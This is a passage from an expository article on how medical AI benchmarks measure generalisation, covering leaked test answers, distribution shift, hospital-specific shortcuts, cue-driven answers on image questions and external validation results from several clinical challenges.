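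The scanner correction raised AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 for some models but gave no gain for the graph network, the type of model at the centre of the original pipeline. This is an upper estimate, because the strict version gives a new site no correction at all. Whether this is a leak is debatable, since a hospital could collect scans without diagnoses before it starts using a model and fit the correction to them. Ubaida and colleagues accept that the practice may be legitimate, but point out that it can improve results by more than papers in this field usually report for a new network design. A reader comparing two entries would therefore need to know which of them had used it.

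### Hidden answers to public images

Organisers of medical shared tasks often take their images from a public collection and withhold only the answers, which sometimes appear in other available material. CXR-LT's page for an earlier edition, *ICCV CVAMD 2023 Shared Task* (2023), describes 377,110 X-rays with labels extracted from radiology reports. These are the images of MIMIC-CXR, which researchers can obtain together with the reports, as Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) note in *CheXpert Plus*. A team could have looked up the report for a test image and read off the findings. That doesn't mean any team did, but the organisers would have had trouble noticing.

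The 2026 edition had a similar weakness. According to CXR-LT (2026), teams confirmed when they registered that they had access to PadChest, which includes the radiologists' reports in Spanish. Keeping the answers hidden therefore depended largely on the organisers' ban on outside annotations. The rules on AIcrowd's *MEDIQA 2021* page, for an earlier contest in summarising radiology reports, let teams use outside resources but barred them from training on the rest of the public collections that had supplied evaluation cases. Such rules are hard to enforce when teams submit only predictions, and teams can be sure of following them only if they know what their models were trained on.

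### What happened to the RadSum23 reports

Stanford's chest X-ray data was better protected at first. In 2019 Stanford published CheXpert, which contains 224,316 images with labels for 14 findings, but kept the written reports private. Nicolson and colleagues state that the hidden X-ray test set of RadSum23 came from this collection. The images were therefore probably public when the contest began, and only the text was new. Teams could use outside data, so they could have trained on these images and the labels, which Stanford had extracted automatically from the reports. This would probably have helped little, because the organisers gave every team the findings section, which contains far more detail than the 14 labels.

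The reports later became public. In May 2024 Chambon and colleagues released CheXpert Plus, which pairs the images with 187,711 reports, nearly all of which include an impression. Its authors include all four organisers named in ACL's call for RadSum23. It omits only 186 studies from the original CheXpert. If all 1,000 hidden RadSum23 cases came from the original collection, researchers can now access at least 814 of the withheld impressions, and probably almost all of them. This estimate is based on the counts, not on matching individual reports.

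Some of the reports had probably been released even earlier. Stanford AIMI's *Shared task on Large-Scale Radiology Report Generation* (2024), the page for RadSum23's successor, lists 46,603 CheXpert reports with a findings section in its training and validation data. CheXpert Plus has 47,328 such reports, so all but 725 were in that data. Every RadSum23 case had a findings section, so if the 1,000 cases are among the 47,328, the 2024 teams received at least 275 of them for training or validation.

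None of this affects the RadSum23 ranking, since entries were due in April 2023, but it does affect newer models' scores on the same 1,000 reports. The set is no longer reliably hidden. For a model trained on CheXpert Plus, it isn't out-of-domain either, even if the developers removed those 1,000 cases, because the model has learned from other Stanford reports. A developer who used no Stanford data can still treat it as a public out-of-domain test set. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for models that write radiology reports, uses CheXpert Plus as one of its test sets, so its scores on that set are hard to compare unless readers know which models trained on Stanford data. *ReXrank* also scores models on a separate set of 10,000 studies.

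CheXpert also had a contest in recognising findings on its images, and those answers are now public too. AuntMinnie's *Stanford launches huge dataset of chest x-rays for AI* reported that teams submitted code, which Stanford ran on X-rays from 500 patients the models had not seen. Anyone who accepts the terms can now download Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize*, which contains radiologists' outlines of ten findings on the 668 test X-rays from those patients. If an image has an outline of a collapsed lung, the answer for that finding was "yes".

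There are good reasons to publish. Chambon and colleagues point out that CheXpert Plus lets developers train on large English-language collections from two institutions instead of one, which may do more for generalisation than another hidden test would. Publishing the answers also lets others check them. The Radiological Society of North America's catalogue entry *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (2019) describes an analysis in which eight annotators of the test set agreed well on collapsed lungs but poorly on pneumonia. Some organisers prefer to keep the answers hidden. In the forum thread *Release of label* (amir251mosavi, 2022), a participant in ATLAS, a contest in outlining stroke damage on MRI scans, asked when the hidden answers would come out. The organiser replied that there were no plans to release them, so that people could keep using the test sets for unbiased evaluation.

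### Pretrained models and the limits of detection

Unlike a team that trains a small model from scratch, a team that starts from a large pretrained model often can't list every case used in training, because the developer may not have published the training data or may not know which copies and extracts it contains. Chambon and colleagues released several language and image models trained on CheXpert Plus, and a team that builds on one of them inherits what that model learned from the Stanford reports, even if the team never opens the dataset. The dataset's licence forbids redistribution, which makes it less likely that a general web crawl has picked up the reports, but it doesn't prevent researchers from training on them legitimately and then sharing the model.

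Searching for near-duplicates, as Vangala and colleagues did, gives the most direct evidence of leakage, but it requires both the test set and the training data, so outsiders can't do it when a model's training data are secret. It also misses different images of the same patient and reworded or translated reports.

If the training data are unavailable, an investigator can test the model for signs of memorisation. Ubaida and colleagues trained a network to detect autism using half of their participants, then tried to tell from its outputs who had been in that half. The simplest method, which relies on models tending to be more confident about cases they were trained on, scored 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing. The network itself scored only 0.610 at detecting autism in the other half. A score of 0.715 is enough to show that the network had memorised something about the training group, but far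 too low to tell reliably whether any one person was in it. Adding random noise to the outputs lowered the score to 0.539, although the network had memorised just as much. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model was not trained on the test cases.

The usual way to check a language model for leakage is to supply the first half of a test report and see whether the model continues it word for word. The result can be hard to interpret for radiology reports because thousands of them contain the same stock phrases, and a model could complete "no acute cardiopulmonary" correctly without having seen that particular report. Reproducing a long, unusual passage would be much better evidence of leakage. A model that can't reproduce a report may still have learned the diagnosis from it.

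The safest approach is to collect new cases after the developers have finished training the model, so that it cannot have trained on them. This is expensive, and models trained later may have seen the cases. New cases from the same hospital can still contain the same shortcuts, and some may come from patients who are also in the old data. A lower score on the new cases is also hard to interpret, because they may be harder or the hospital may have changed its scanners. Scoring a second model known to have seen neither the old nor the new cases would help to separate these explanations, although the two control models in the brain-tumour study gave conflicting results about which images were harder.

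## What does a test set from another source measure?

Besides being new to the model, cases from another hospital differ from the training cases in other ways. The patients may be sicker, the disease may be rarer, the scanner may produce brighter images, and the doctors who supplied the reference answers may have followed different rules. A lower score can therefore have several causes, as with the Stanford reports in RadSum23.

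### Kinds of distribution shift

Write x for an input, such as an X-ray or a clinical note, and y for its answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Each source has its own joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often every combination of input and answer occurs there. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the training data and the test data. Because

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

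where P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, the difference can arise in several places:

- Changed inputs, or covariate shift: P(x) differs, but any given input would still get the same answer. The cause may be a new scanner, an older population or another writing style, such as the longer findings sections in the Stanford reports of RadSum23.
- Changed prevalence, or label shift: P(y) differs, but ill patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones.
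- Changed labelling rules, or concept shift: P(y | x) differs, because the same X-ray would get one answer at one hospital and another answer elsewhere.
- Unseen classes, like the six extra findings in CXR-LT 2026.

Hospitals rarely differ in only one of these ways. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) compares four large datasets that researchers often use to test one another's models. MIMIC-CXR contains an unusually high number of critically ill patients, ChestX-ray14 comes from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), CheXpert comes from Stanford, and PadChest comes from a hospital in Spain. The datasets also label findings differently. If a radiologist wrote that fluid around the lung could not be ruled out, CheXpert labels the finding "uncertain", whereas ChestX-ray14 often records such cases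 as yes or no.

Each kind of shift needs a different response. Arithmetic can correct for a change in prevalence. If the labelling rules have changed, a lower score may not be due to a flaw in the model. When people say that a model failed to generalise, they usually mean that it did worse because the inputs changed.

### The same model at two prevalences

Suppose a model's sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) are both 0.90 at two hospitals. At the first, 20% of patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 180 of the 200 who are ill and 80 of the 800 who are healthy, so its precision is 180/260, or 69%. At the second, only 2% have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, the model flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy, so its precision is 18/116, or 16%.

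F1 falls from 0.78 to 0.26, although the model treats an ill or healthy patient in exactly the same way at both hospitals. Accuracy is 0.90 both times, and AUC doesn't change either. A reader who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work out the precision at any prevalence p:

precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

An organiser can also avoid the problem by keeping prevalence the same across sources, as the PhysioNet Challenge 2025 did.

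The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one source to another, which is often doubtful. If a hospital admits only severe pneumonia, the disease will be more obvious on its X-rays, and the same model will probably detect a larger share of cases. The average severity of the cases can therefore affect a score even if the share of ill patients is the same.

### Shortcuts that work at one hospital

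In 2018, Zech and colleagues described a well-known example of a medical shortcut in neural networks that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospital systems. The networks could identify the hospital an image came from, which helped them predict pneumonia because its rate differed greatly between hospitals. One clue to the hospital was the metal token that staff place beside the patient to mark left or right. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) mentions these tokens and chest tubes as features that pneumonia models have relied on.

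A model can score well above chance by recognising only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 2% do. The model gives every patient from A the same high risk score and every patient from B the same low one. Hospital A has 300 of the 320 ill patients, and hospital B has 980 of the 1,680 healthy ones. If we pick one ill and one healthy patient at random, the ill patient gets the higher score 55% of the time and the two tie 43% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.76. At either hospital alone, the model's AUC would be 0.5.

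In 2021 DeGrave and colleagues found similar shortcuts in models for detecting COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, researchers often took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. As with the brain-tumour scans on Kaggle, models could then score very highly on an in-domain test set by recognising which collection an image came from. The models performed much worse on images from other hospitals.

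Today's standard collections also contain shortcuts of this kind. Rafferty and Rajan trained a model to identify which dataset a chest X-ray came from, and it did so with nearly perfect accuracy. The same information could help a disease model whenever disease rates differ between its training sources.

A test set from another source can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Rafferty and Rajan note that pacemakers can stand in for chronic heart disease in CheXpert. A hospital's style of metal token is local, but people with pacemakers tend to have heart disease everywhere. A model that relies on pacemakers could do well at many outside hospitals and still miss patients with untreated heart disease, who would benefit most from the diagnosis. Good results on an outside dataset are therefore weaker evidence that a model avoids shortcuts than bad results are that it uses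 them.

### Shortcuts in exam questions

General-purpose models can also find shortcuts, but usually different ones, because their developers don't train them on one hospital's images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, tested six such models on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with a medical image. GPT-5 answered 80.9% of the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from *JAMA*, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them.

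A good description may be enough for a diagnosis, so a high score without the image isn't necessarily suspicious. Gu and colleagues therefore picked out 175 questions from the *New England Journal* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, while guessing would give 20%. Three other models scored between 33% and 38% without the image. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

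The models must have found some information in the answer options or remembered it from training. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. This suggests that the original combination of options contained clues to the answer. For instance, an examiner who wants plausible wrong answers may choose diseases that resemble the right one, which makes the right one the most typical of the group. The model may also have remembered some answers, since many of the questions are public and it could have recognised the list of options.

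Other results in the study are less convincing. When GPT-5 answered without images, changing the order of the options lowered its score by 5.7 points, or ten answers out of 175. Gu and colleagues interpret this as reliance on position. With images, the same change raised its score by 4.6 points, which they attribute mainly to chance. Treating both changes with caution would be more consistent, although several models did lose a few points without images. In another test, they replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The model may have failed to use the new images properly, or the images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

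Much stronger models have since replaced these, but they are still tested on questions with such cues. *MedQA-MM* (September 2026) examined six sets of medical image questions for hints in the text, the options and the images themselves. On its filtered set of 1,000 questions, accuracy fell to 5.21% for models given only the text and to 12.33% for models given only the options. If the questions have four or five options each, both figures are well below what guessing would achieve, probably because the filter removed questions that the tested models got right, including some they guessed. If so, a different model would probably score higher without the images, so the low figures don't prove that the filter removed every shortcut.

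New questions from the same editors would probably contain the same kinds of cue. Questions from another source would help only if their writers chose the incorrect answer options in a different way.

### Testing four chest X-ray collections against one another

Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of image network on each of the four collections and tested every network on all four. The networks had to recognise six categories: pneumonia, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, signs of lung cancer, fluid around the lung, and no finding. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. The study used only X-rays taken from back to front, because networks can use the direction of the beam as a shortcut.

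The table gives the AUC for each pair of collections, averaged over the seven networks.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.858 | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.665 |
| CheXpert | 0.627 | 0.806 | 0.547 | 0.696 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.616 | 0.512 | 0.904 | 0.821 |
| PadChest | 0.549 | 0.588 | 0.813 | 0.937 |

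On every collection, the networks trained on it did best. Scores on other collections depended more on the choice of collections than on the choice of network. Averaged over the seven networks, scores for the twelve pairs of different training and test collections range from 0.51 to 0.82. Averaged over those pairs, the networks' scores range only from 0.57 to 0.66. Networks could still differ widely within one pair. Of those trained on CheXpert, one scored 0.880 on PadChest and another only 0.543. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A network's performance on the collection it was trained on was also a poor predictor of its performance on others. DenseNet161 had the highest AUC of this kind on three of the four collections but came sixth of seven on average across the other pairs.

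F1 fell more sharply than AUC. EfficientNetV2-S, trained on PadChest, had an AUC of 0.941 on PadChest and 0.807 on ChestX-ray14, while its F1 fell from 0.875 to 0.398. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the cut-off for flagging a finding, and Rafferty and Rajan set the cut-offs on data from the training source and left them unchanged. A network that gives consistently higher risk scores on another hospital's images will then flag too many patients, even if it ranks them well. ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14, flagged almost every patient in MIMIC-CXR, with an average sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001, although its AUC of 0.664 was poor but better than chance.

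A hospital could fix part of such a failure by choosing a new cut-off using a small local sample, whereas a low AUC would require a better model. Keeping the old cut-offs is a fair test if the hospital would use the model unchanged, but too harsh if it would adjust the model first.

Differences in prevalence also contribute to the fall in F1. Collapsed lungs made up 10% of the CheXpert cases and 0.2% of the PadChest cases in this study. The researchers had removed many cases to make the categories more balanced before they split the data, so these shares are not the hospitals' real rates.

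The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because some of the home F1 scores are hard to reconcile with the other figures. ConvNeXt-S has a reported F1 of 0.693 on MIMIC-CXR, but its average sensitivity of 0.795 and specificity of 0.549 would give an F1 of about 0.39 for a category that makes up one sixth of the cases, the average share here. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on one cut-off, also fell more than AUC. For networks trained on PadChest, it dropped by more than 0.5 on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

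The AUC of 0.524 for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert is also surprisingly low. Both collections come from large American hospitals, and the same program extracted the labels from their reports. A network that can recognise fluid around the lung in Boston should usually do better than guessing in California. A difference in how the researchers or the hospitals prepared the image files may explain part of the low score. Such a difference would still cause trouble in practice, but it would provide little evidence about whether the network had learned what disease looks like.

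### What happens when the new hospital joins the training data

An organiser can compare home and outside scores, then let teams train on the new source and see how much of the drop in score disappears. *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health* (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, 2023) describes a task that did this. Fifteen teams built programs to find information in medical notes about patients' alcohol, drug and tobacco use, work and housing. From a phrase such as "denies smoking", a program had to record that the note mentioned tobacco and that the patient did not currently use it. The score was F1 over all such items.

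The notes came from MIMIC-III, the Boston database, and from hospitals of the University of Washington (UW). The organisers combined them in three subtasks:

| Subtask | Training notes | Test notes | How the test notes were chosen | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, extraction | 1,504 from Boston | 373 from Boston | At random | 0.901 |
| B, generalisability | The same 1,504 | 2,010 from Washington | About 69% by active learning | 0.774 |
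| C, learning transfer | The same 1,504 plus 2,010 from Washington | 518 from Washington | At random | 0.889 |

This design is well reasoned because subtask C helps to decide between two explanations for a fall in score from subtask A to subtask B. Washington's notes could have been unfamiliar to the programs, or they could have been harder for any program. Training on those notes should restore the score if the problem was unfamiliarity, but not if the notes were harder. The score recovered almost completely, and the same team came first in all three subtasks. A reader could conclude that unfamiliarity lowered F1 by about 0.115, the difference between subtasks B and C, and that only the remaining 0.012 came from harder notes.

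The flaw is that subtasks B and C used different Washington notes. Subtask B was tested on the notes that later became the Washington training and development data. The organisers had picked 79% of the 1,751 training notes by active learning, a method for choosing the cases from which a model is likely to learn most. It favoured notes that differed from one another and notes for which a simpler model's predictions were uncertain, as measured by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. Entropy is 1 bit when a model gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and 0.29 bits when it gives them 95% and 5%.

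Notes that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Active learning also increased the share of notes with risk factors, such as unstable housing and the use of several drugs. Lybarger and colleagues found that programs did worse on these factors than on protective factors such as living with family. The test notes for subtask B were therefore probably harder than typical notes from the same hospitals. The 518 notes for subtask C were a random sample.

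The move to Washington therefore probably explains only part of the fall from 0.901 to 0.774, and training on Washington data only part of the rise to 0.889. The rise may also be due to the amount of training data, because teams in subtask C had more than twice as many training notes in total. But they had only two days between receiving the Washington training data and submitting their predictions, compared with almost four months for the Boston data, so they might have done even better with more time.

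The comparison between subtasks A and C is sounder because both used random test notes. It suggests that ordinary Washington notes are not much harder than Boston notes for a program trained on both, but it doesn't show how a program trained only on Boston notes would do on ordinary Washington notes.

The task's own data could provide a good estimate. The test set for subtask B included 259 development notes, which the organisers had chosen at random. Scoring the subtask B predictions on those notes alone would remove the effect of active learning without any new annotation. Running the Boston-trained programs on the same 518 notes as the subtask C programs would be an even better comparison, because only the training data would differ.

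### When outside data give higher scores

The choice of cases can also make an outside test set easier. For the six unseen findings in the second task of CXR-LT 2026, Dong and colleagues compared the results on the 305 internal images from PadChest-GR with those on the 79 from the NIH. All three teams whose results they analysed had a higher mean average precision on the outside images:

| Team | Mean average precision, PadChest-GR | Mean average precision, NIH | AUC, PadChest-GR | AUC, NIH |
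|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVMAIL x MIHL | 0.436 | 0.514 | 0.767 | 0.840 |
| Cool Peace | 0.272 | 0.385 | 0.647 | 0.629 |
| Zuang | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.560 | 0.525 |

AUC rose for only one team and fell slightly for the other two. This suggests that part of the rise in average precision came from differences in how common the findings were, which affect average precision but not AUC. Scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, was present in 80% of the PadChest-GR images and 35% of the NIH images. Bullae, large air pockets in the lung, were present in 5% of the PadChest-GR images and 27% of the NIH images, and enlarged lymph nodes in 3% and 19%.

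Prevalence can have a large effect on average precision. If a model's risk scores followed normal distributions with equal spread and its AUC were 0.80, its average precision for bullae would be about 0.22 at the PadChest-GR prevalence and 0.61 at the NIH prevalence. For scoliosis it would fall from 0.94 to 0.69. With an AUC of 0.80 for every finding in both sets, the mean average precision over the findings present would rise from about 0.37 to 0.42. The actual increases were 0.08 for the winner, 0.11 for Cool Peace and 0.02 for Zuang, so prevalence could account for much of the pattern but probably not all of it. The two means also don't cover exactly the same findings, because the PadChest-GR set contained no infarctions (areas of dead lung tissue) and the NIH set contained three. The NIH set contained only one case of osteopenia (low bone density).

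The way the organisers selected the NIH images may also have helped. They used reports to find 159 candidates, which two radiologists read independently. Both radiologists confirmed a target finding in 30 images. They disagreed on another 53, and a more experienced radiologist confirmed 49 of those. The organisers kept only these 79 images. Dong and colleagues suggest that this process may have favoured clear, typical examples. That is plausible for the 30 images on which both radiologists agreed, but the other 49 can't all have been obvious, since the same two radiologists disagreed about them.

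Every image in both sets contained at least one of the six findings, so the models had to tell the findings apart, for example scoliosis from an enlarged thyroid, but never had to recognise an X-ray with none of them. Neither score is a good estimate of how the models would do in a clinic where most patients have none of the six.

The images were also labelled differently. For PadChest-GR, radiologists had reviewed findings extracted from written reports, and the organisers matched these to the six categories. For the NIH images, the radiologists looked directly for the six findings. A report may not mention mild bone loss in a patient who came in with a cough. If a model detects it, that correct answer could be scored as a mistake under the PadChest-GR labels.

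The PadChest-GR images also had about seven times as many pixels as the NIH images, but this probably mattered little because all three teams shrank the images to 224 pixels a side. X-rays taken from front to back, which are common for patients too ill to stand, made up 18% of the NIH set and 2% of the PadChest-GR set.

PadChest may not have been in-domain for every team. The winner's model was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and recognised the findings by comparing images with written descriptions. Dong and colleagues describe no further training on PadChest for this task. If there was none, both test sets were out-of-domain for the model, and its higher score on the American images may reflect its American training data.

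The NIH set was also very small. The 95% confidence intervals for the winner's mean average precision were 0.371 to 0.538 on PadChest-GR and 0.486 to 0.673 on the NIH images, so it is uncertain how much better the model really did on the outside images. Dong and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and say it doesn't show that outside data is easier in general.

### Separating lost ability from harder cases

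A raw change in score mixes a loss of ability with a change in the difficulty of the cases. To separate them, one needs a second model that learned from the new source, scored on the same new cases. Write S(A→B) for the score of a model trained on source A and tested on source B. Then

S(A→A) − S(A→B) = [S(A→A) − S(B→B)] + [S(B→B) − S(A→B)].

The left side is the drop in score that a leaderboard would show. The first bracket compares two models, each tested on the source it was trained on, so it estimates how much harder source B is. The second bracket compares a model trained elsewhere with one trained on source B, using the same cases, so it estimates how much performance is lost by training elsewhere.

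The chest X-ray study provides all the scores for this calculation, using the averages in the table above:

| Move | Fall in AUC | Due to harder cases | Due to training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest to ChestX-ray14 | 0.124 | 0.033 | 0.091 |
| ChestX-ray14 to PadChest | 0.083 | −0.033 | 0.116 |
| CheXpert to PadChest | 0.110 | −0.131 | 0.241 |

The networks trained on ChestX-ray14 had a smaller raw fall in performance on another collection than those trained on PadChest, but a slightly larger loss when compared with local networks. The raw fall understates their loss because PadChest, on which they were tested, has easier cases. The difference is greater for the networks trained on CheXpert, which lost more than twice as much as the raw fall suggests.

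The local model is an imperfect baseline. It should have about as many training cases as the outside model, but the collections in this study ranged from 14,180 to 35,892 images. It may also benefit from local shortcuts, which raise S(B→B) and make the outside model look worse than it is. It also learns local labelling habits, so if Spanish and American radiologists record mild findings differently, the outside model can lose points for a reading that doctors at the hospital that supplied its training data would have accepted. To remove this last effect, the same radiologists would have to label samples from both sources under one set of rules.

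Another approach keeps the same cases and changes only the inputs. Dong and colleagues enlarged or shrank each test image by 10%, shifted it by 10%, and added random noise to about half of the images. The patients and answers stayed the same, so any drop in scores had to come from the altered images. In the main task, the winner's mean average precision dropped from 0.585 to 0.529, and the fifth-placed team's dropped from 0.395 to 0.302. All six teams in the analysis did worse, and their order did not change. This method isolates the effect of changed inputs much better than testing on data from a new hospital, but artificial noise and shifts only roughly imitate another hospital's scanner, and the test includes no new patients.

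## How far do scores fall on data from a new source?

When organisers test models on a new source, some scores barely change, and others fall below the score of a program that does nothing. These results are hard to compare across competitions because each uses its own metric. The PhysioNet Challenge 2025 makes comparison easier because it scored the same models on several sources and kept prevalence near 2% in all of them.

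### Patients with fewer symptoms

The Challenge was to detect Chagas disease from ECGs. Each model gave every recording a risk score, and its result was the share of all true cases found among the 5% of recordings it rated highest-risk. Reyna and colleagues chose 5% because Brazil has blood tests for roughly that share of people. Results could range from 0.05 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one.

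Teams trained their models on three public collections and received feedback scores on part of a private Brazilian collection, REDS-II. The final test used the rest of REDS-II and two other private Brazilian collections, SaMi-Trop 3 and ELSA-Brasil. None of the private collections was in the training data, so even the feedback scores measure performance on out-of-domain data.

| | REDS-II (feedback) | REDS-II (test) | SaMi-Trop 3 (test) | ELSA-Brasil (test) |
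|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all teams | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| Biomed-Cardio (1st) | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |
| DlaskaLabMUI (2nd) | 0.440 | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 |
| AIChagas (3rd) | 0.360 | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 |

(The paper prints the second median as 0.0275, but the 1.4% fall it reports only fits 0.275.)

The median score hardly changed between the two parts of REDS-II, so there is little sign that teams had overfitted to the feedback set. It fell by 15% on SaMi-Trop 3 and by 64% on ELSA-Brasil. Reyna and colleagues explain that the SaMi-Trop 3 patients resembled those in REDS-II but had been recorded with different machines and routines. ELSA-Brasil also used different machines and routines, and more of the people in it had no symptoms.

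This explanation is plausible because Chagas disease can go for years without damaging the heart, and an infected person with a healthy heart may have a normal ECG. In that case no model could do well on ELSA-Brasil. Measuring how much of the fall is due to harder cases would require the score of a model trained on ELSA-Brasil, and no such model took part.

Of the three test sources, ELSA-Brasil is the most like a national screening campaign. The best models still found nearly three times as many infected people there as random testing would. ELSA-Brasil includes about 280 infected people. The top three teams overall found 35, 33 and 36 of them, so third-placed AIChagas did slightly better there than the two teams ranked above it.

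The final ranking used the mean of the three test scores. Biomed-Cardio led DlaskaLabMUI by 0.040, and 0.037 of this came from REDS-II. REDS-II is a fragile basis for a ranking because the organisers brought its prevalence down to 2% by copying recordings. The test set had 280 recordings from infected people and 280 from uninfected people, and they made about 48 slightly altered copies of each uninfected recording. The top 5% of the enlarged set is 686 recordings. For Biomed-Cardio, 131 of these were true cases and 555 were uninfected. If a model gives all copies of a recording similar risk scores, about a dozen original recordings are enough to produce those 555. A model's score on REDS-II could therefore change a lot depending on how it scored a few unusual ECGs. This may be why DlaskaLabMUI dropped from 0.440 to 0.357 between the two parts of REDS-II while the other two teams improved.

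### Alarms set for another hospital

The PhysioNet Challenge 2019, which had a more dramatic result, asked teams to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care patients. For every hour of a patient's stay, the teams' programs used up to 40 measurements to decide whether to raise an alarm. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Teams trained their programs on data from 40,336 patients in two hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess and Emory. The hidden test set contained other patients from both systems and patients from a third, unnamed system that had supplied no training data. While the competition was open, teams received scores only on hidden patients from Beth Israel Deaconess. At the end, the organisers ran one entry per team on the full test set.

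The score, called utility, rewards an alarm between 12 hours before and 3 hours after the onset of sepsis, with the highest reward at 6 hours before. It penalises missed cases heavily and false alarms lightly. The organisers rescaled it so that perfect predictions score 1 and a program that never raises an alarm scores 0.

Reyna and Clifford (2020) report in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* that the winner scored 0.433 at Beth Israel Deaconess, 0.434 at Emory and −0.123 at the third system. The rest of the top five scored between 0.39 and 0.43 at the first two and between −0.042 and −0.156 at the third. All five would have scored higher at the third system if they had raised no alarms. Under this metric, an alarm in the right window always scores better than no alarm, so a negative total means that false or far too early alarms lost more points than timely ones gained.

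Reyna and colleagues ranked the entries at each hospital system and calculated how well the rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranked by AUC, the entries came in almost the same order at the third system as at the other two (0.94 and 0.95). Ranked by utility, the orders were essentially unrelated (−0.03 and 0.01). Utility, unlike AUC, depends on the cut-off for raising an alarm. The most likely explanation is that many programs used cut-offs that suited the first two systems but raised far too many alarms at the third. This is not certain, because the AUC rankings could have stayed the same even if every AUC had fallen sharply.

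The organisers think that programs did especially badly if they had learned how staff at a particular hospital collect data. For example, if doctors at one hospital measure lactate only when they suspect an infection, having a lactate value at all predicts sepsis. The same rule would cause constant false alarms at a hospital that measures lactate routinely. The organisers also found that most measurements had similar distributions across the hospital systems, which fits this explanation, though Reyna and Clifford put more weight on the differences. The sepsis labels also depended on staff behaviour, because the organisers dated the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics.

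Reyna and Clifford also compared the programs' predictions and found them especially similar at the third hospital system, because many programs made the same errors. A mistake peculiar to one team can't explain these shared errors. The programs used quite different methods but had all learned from the same two hospital systems.

The PANDA challenge, on grading prostate cancer, had a milder form of the same problem and much better results overall. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*. The organisers gave teams 10,616 microscope images of biopsies from two centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Sweden. The algorithms had to label each biopsy benign or grade it from 1 to 5. After the competition, the organisers ran 15 of the algorithms on 741 biopsies from the United States and 330 from another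 laboratory in Stockholm. The developers never had access to these images.

The measure was quadratically weighted kappa (κ):

κ = 1 − (average squared difference from the experts' grade) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The algorithms averaged 0.931 on hidden biopsies from the two training centres, 0.862 on the American ones and 0.868 on the new Swedish ones. On 237 of the American biopsies, they scored 0.828, about the same as 20 American general pathologists, who scored 0.820. This is good evidence that the algorithms could grade biopsies from laboratories they had not trained on.

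The fall in κ on the American set may overstate the loss of accuracy. Only 6% of the American biopsies had the two highest grades, compared with 18% of those from the training centres. When most grades are close together, the difference expected by chance is smaller, so errors of the same size lower κ more. If the algorithms' grades were spread like the experts', the average squared error was about 0.42 at the training centres, 0.46 on the American biopsies and 0.65 on the new Swedish ones. The American fall in κ would then come mostly from the mix of grades, and the Swedish one mostly from larger errors. That is surprising because the pathologist who graded the new Swedish set had also graded the Swedish training biopsies, which should have made it the easier set.

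The algorithms did get worse at recognising benign tissue. Bulten and colleagues give figures for a representative algorithm, the one with the median balanced accuracy:

| | Training centres | United States | New Swedish laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancer | 99.7% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| Specificity | 92.9% | 75.2% | 84.3% |

The algorithm called 25% of benign biopsies cancer on the American set, up from 7%. On the 237 biopsies that pathologists also read, its specificity was 75%, compared with 95% for a representative pathologist. In return, the algorithms missed only 1.9% of cancers on average, while the pathologists missed 7.3%. Bulten and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the change in data combined with cut-offs that teams had chosen using only European biopsies. Differences in grading are an unlikely cause, because the European and American expert panels agreed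 closely when they graded each other's cases (κ of about 0.94).

The result applies only to strong algorithms. The organisers chose the 15 from 33 teams that applied, out of 1,010 in the competition, and all 15 had finished in the top 30. They chose them before running the external tests, so they couldn't have picked the algorithms that did best on those tests. But they did use the scores from the training centres, so 0.931 probably includes some luck and the true fall is probably slightly smaller.

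### Sepsis and death in the same benchmark

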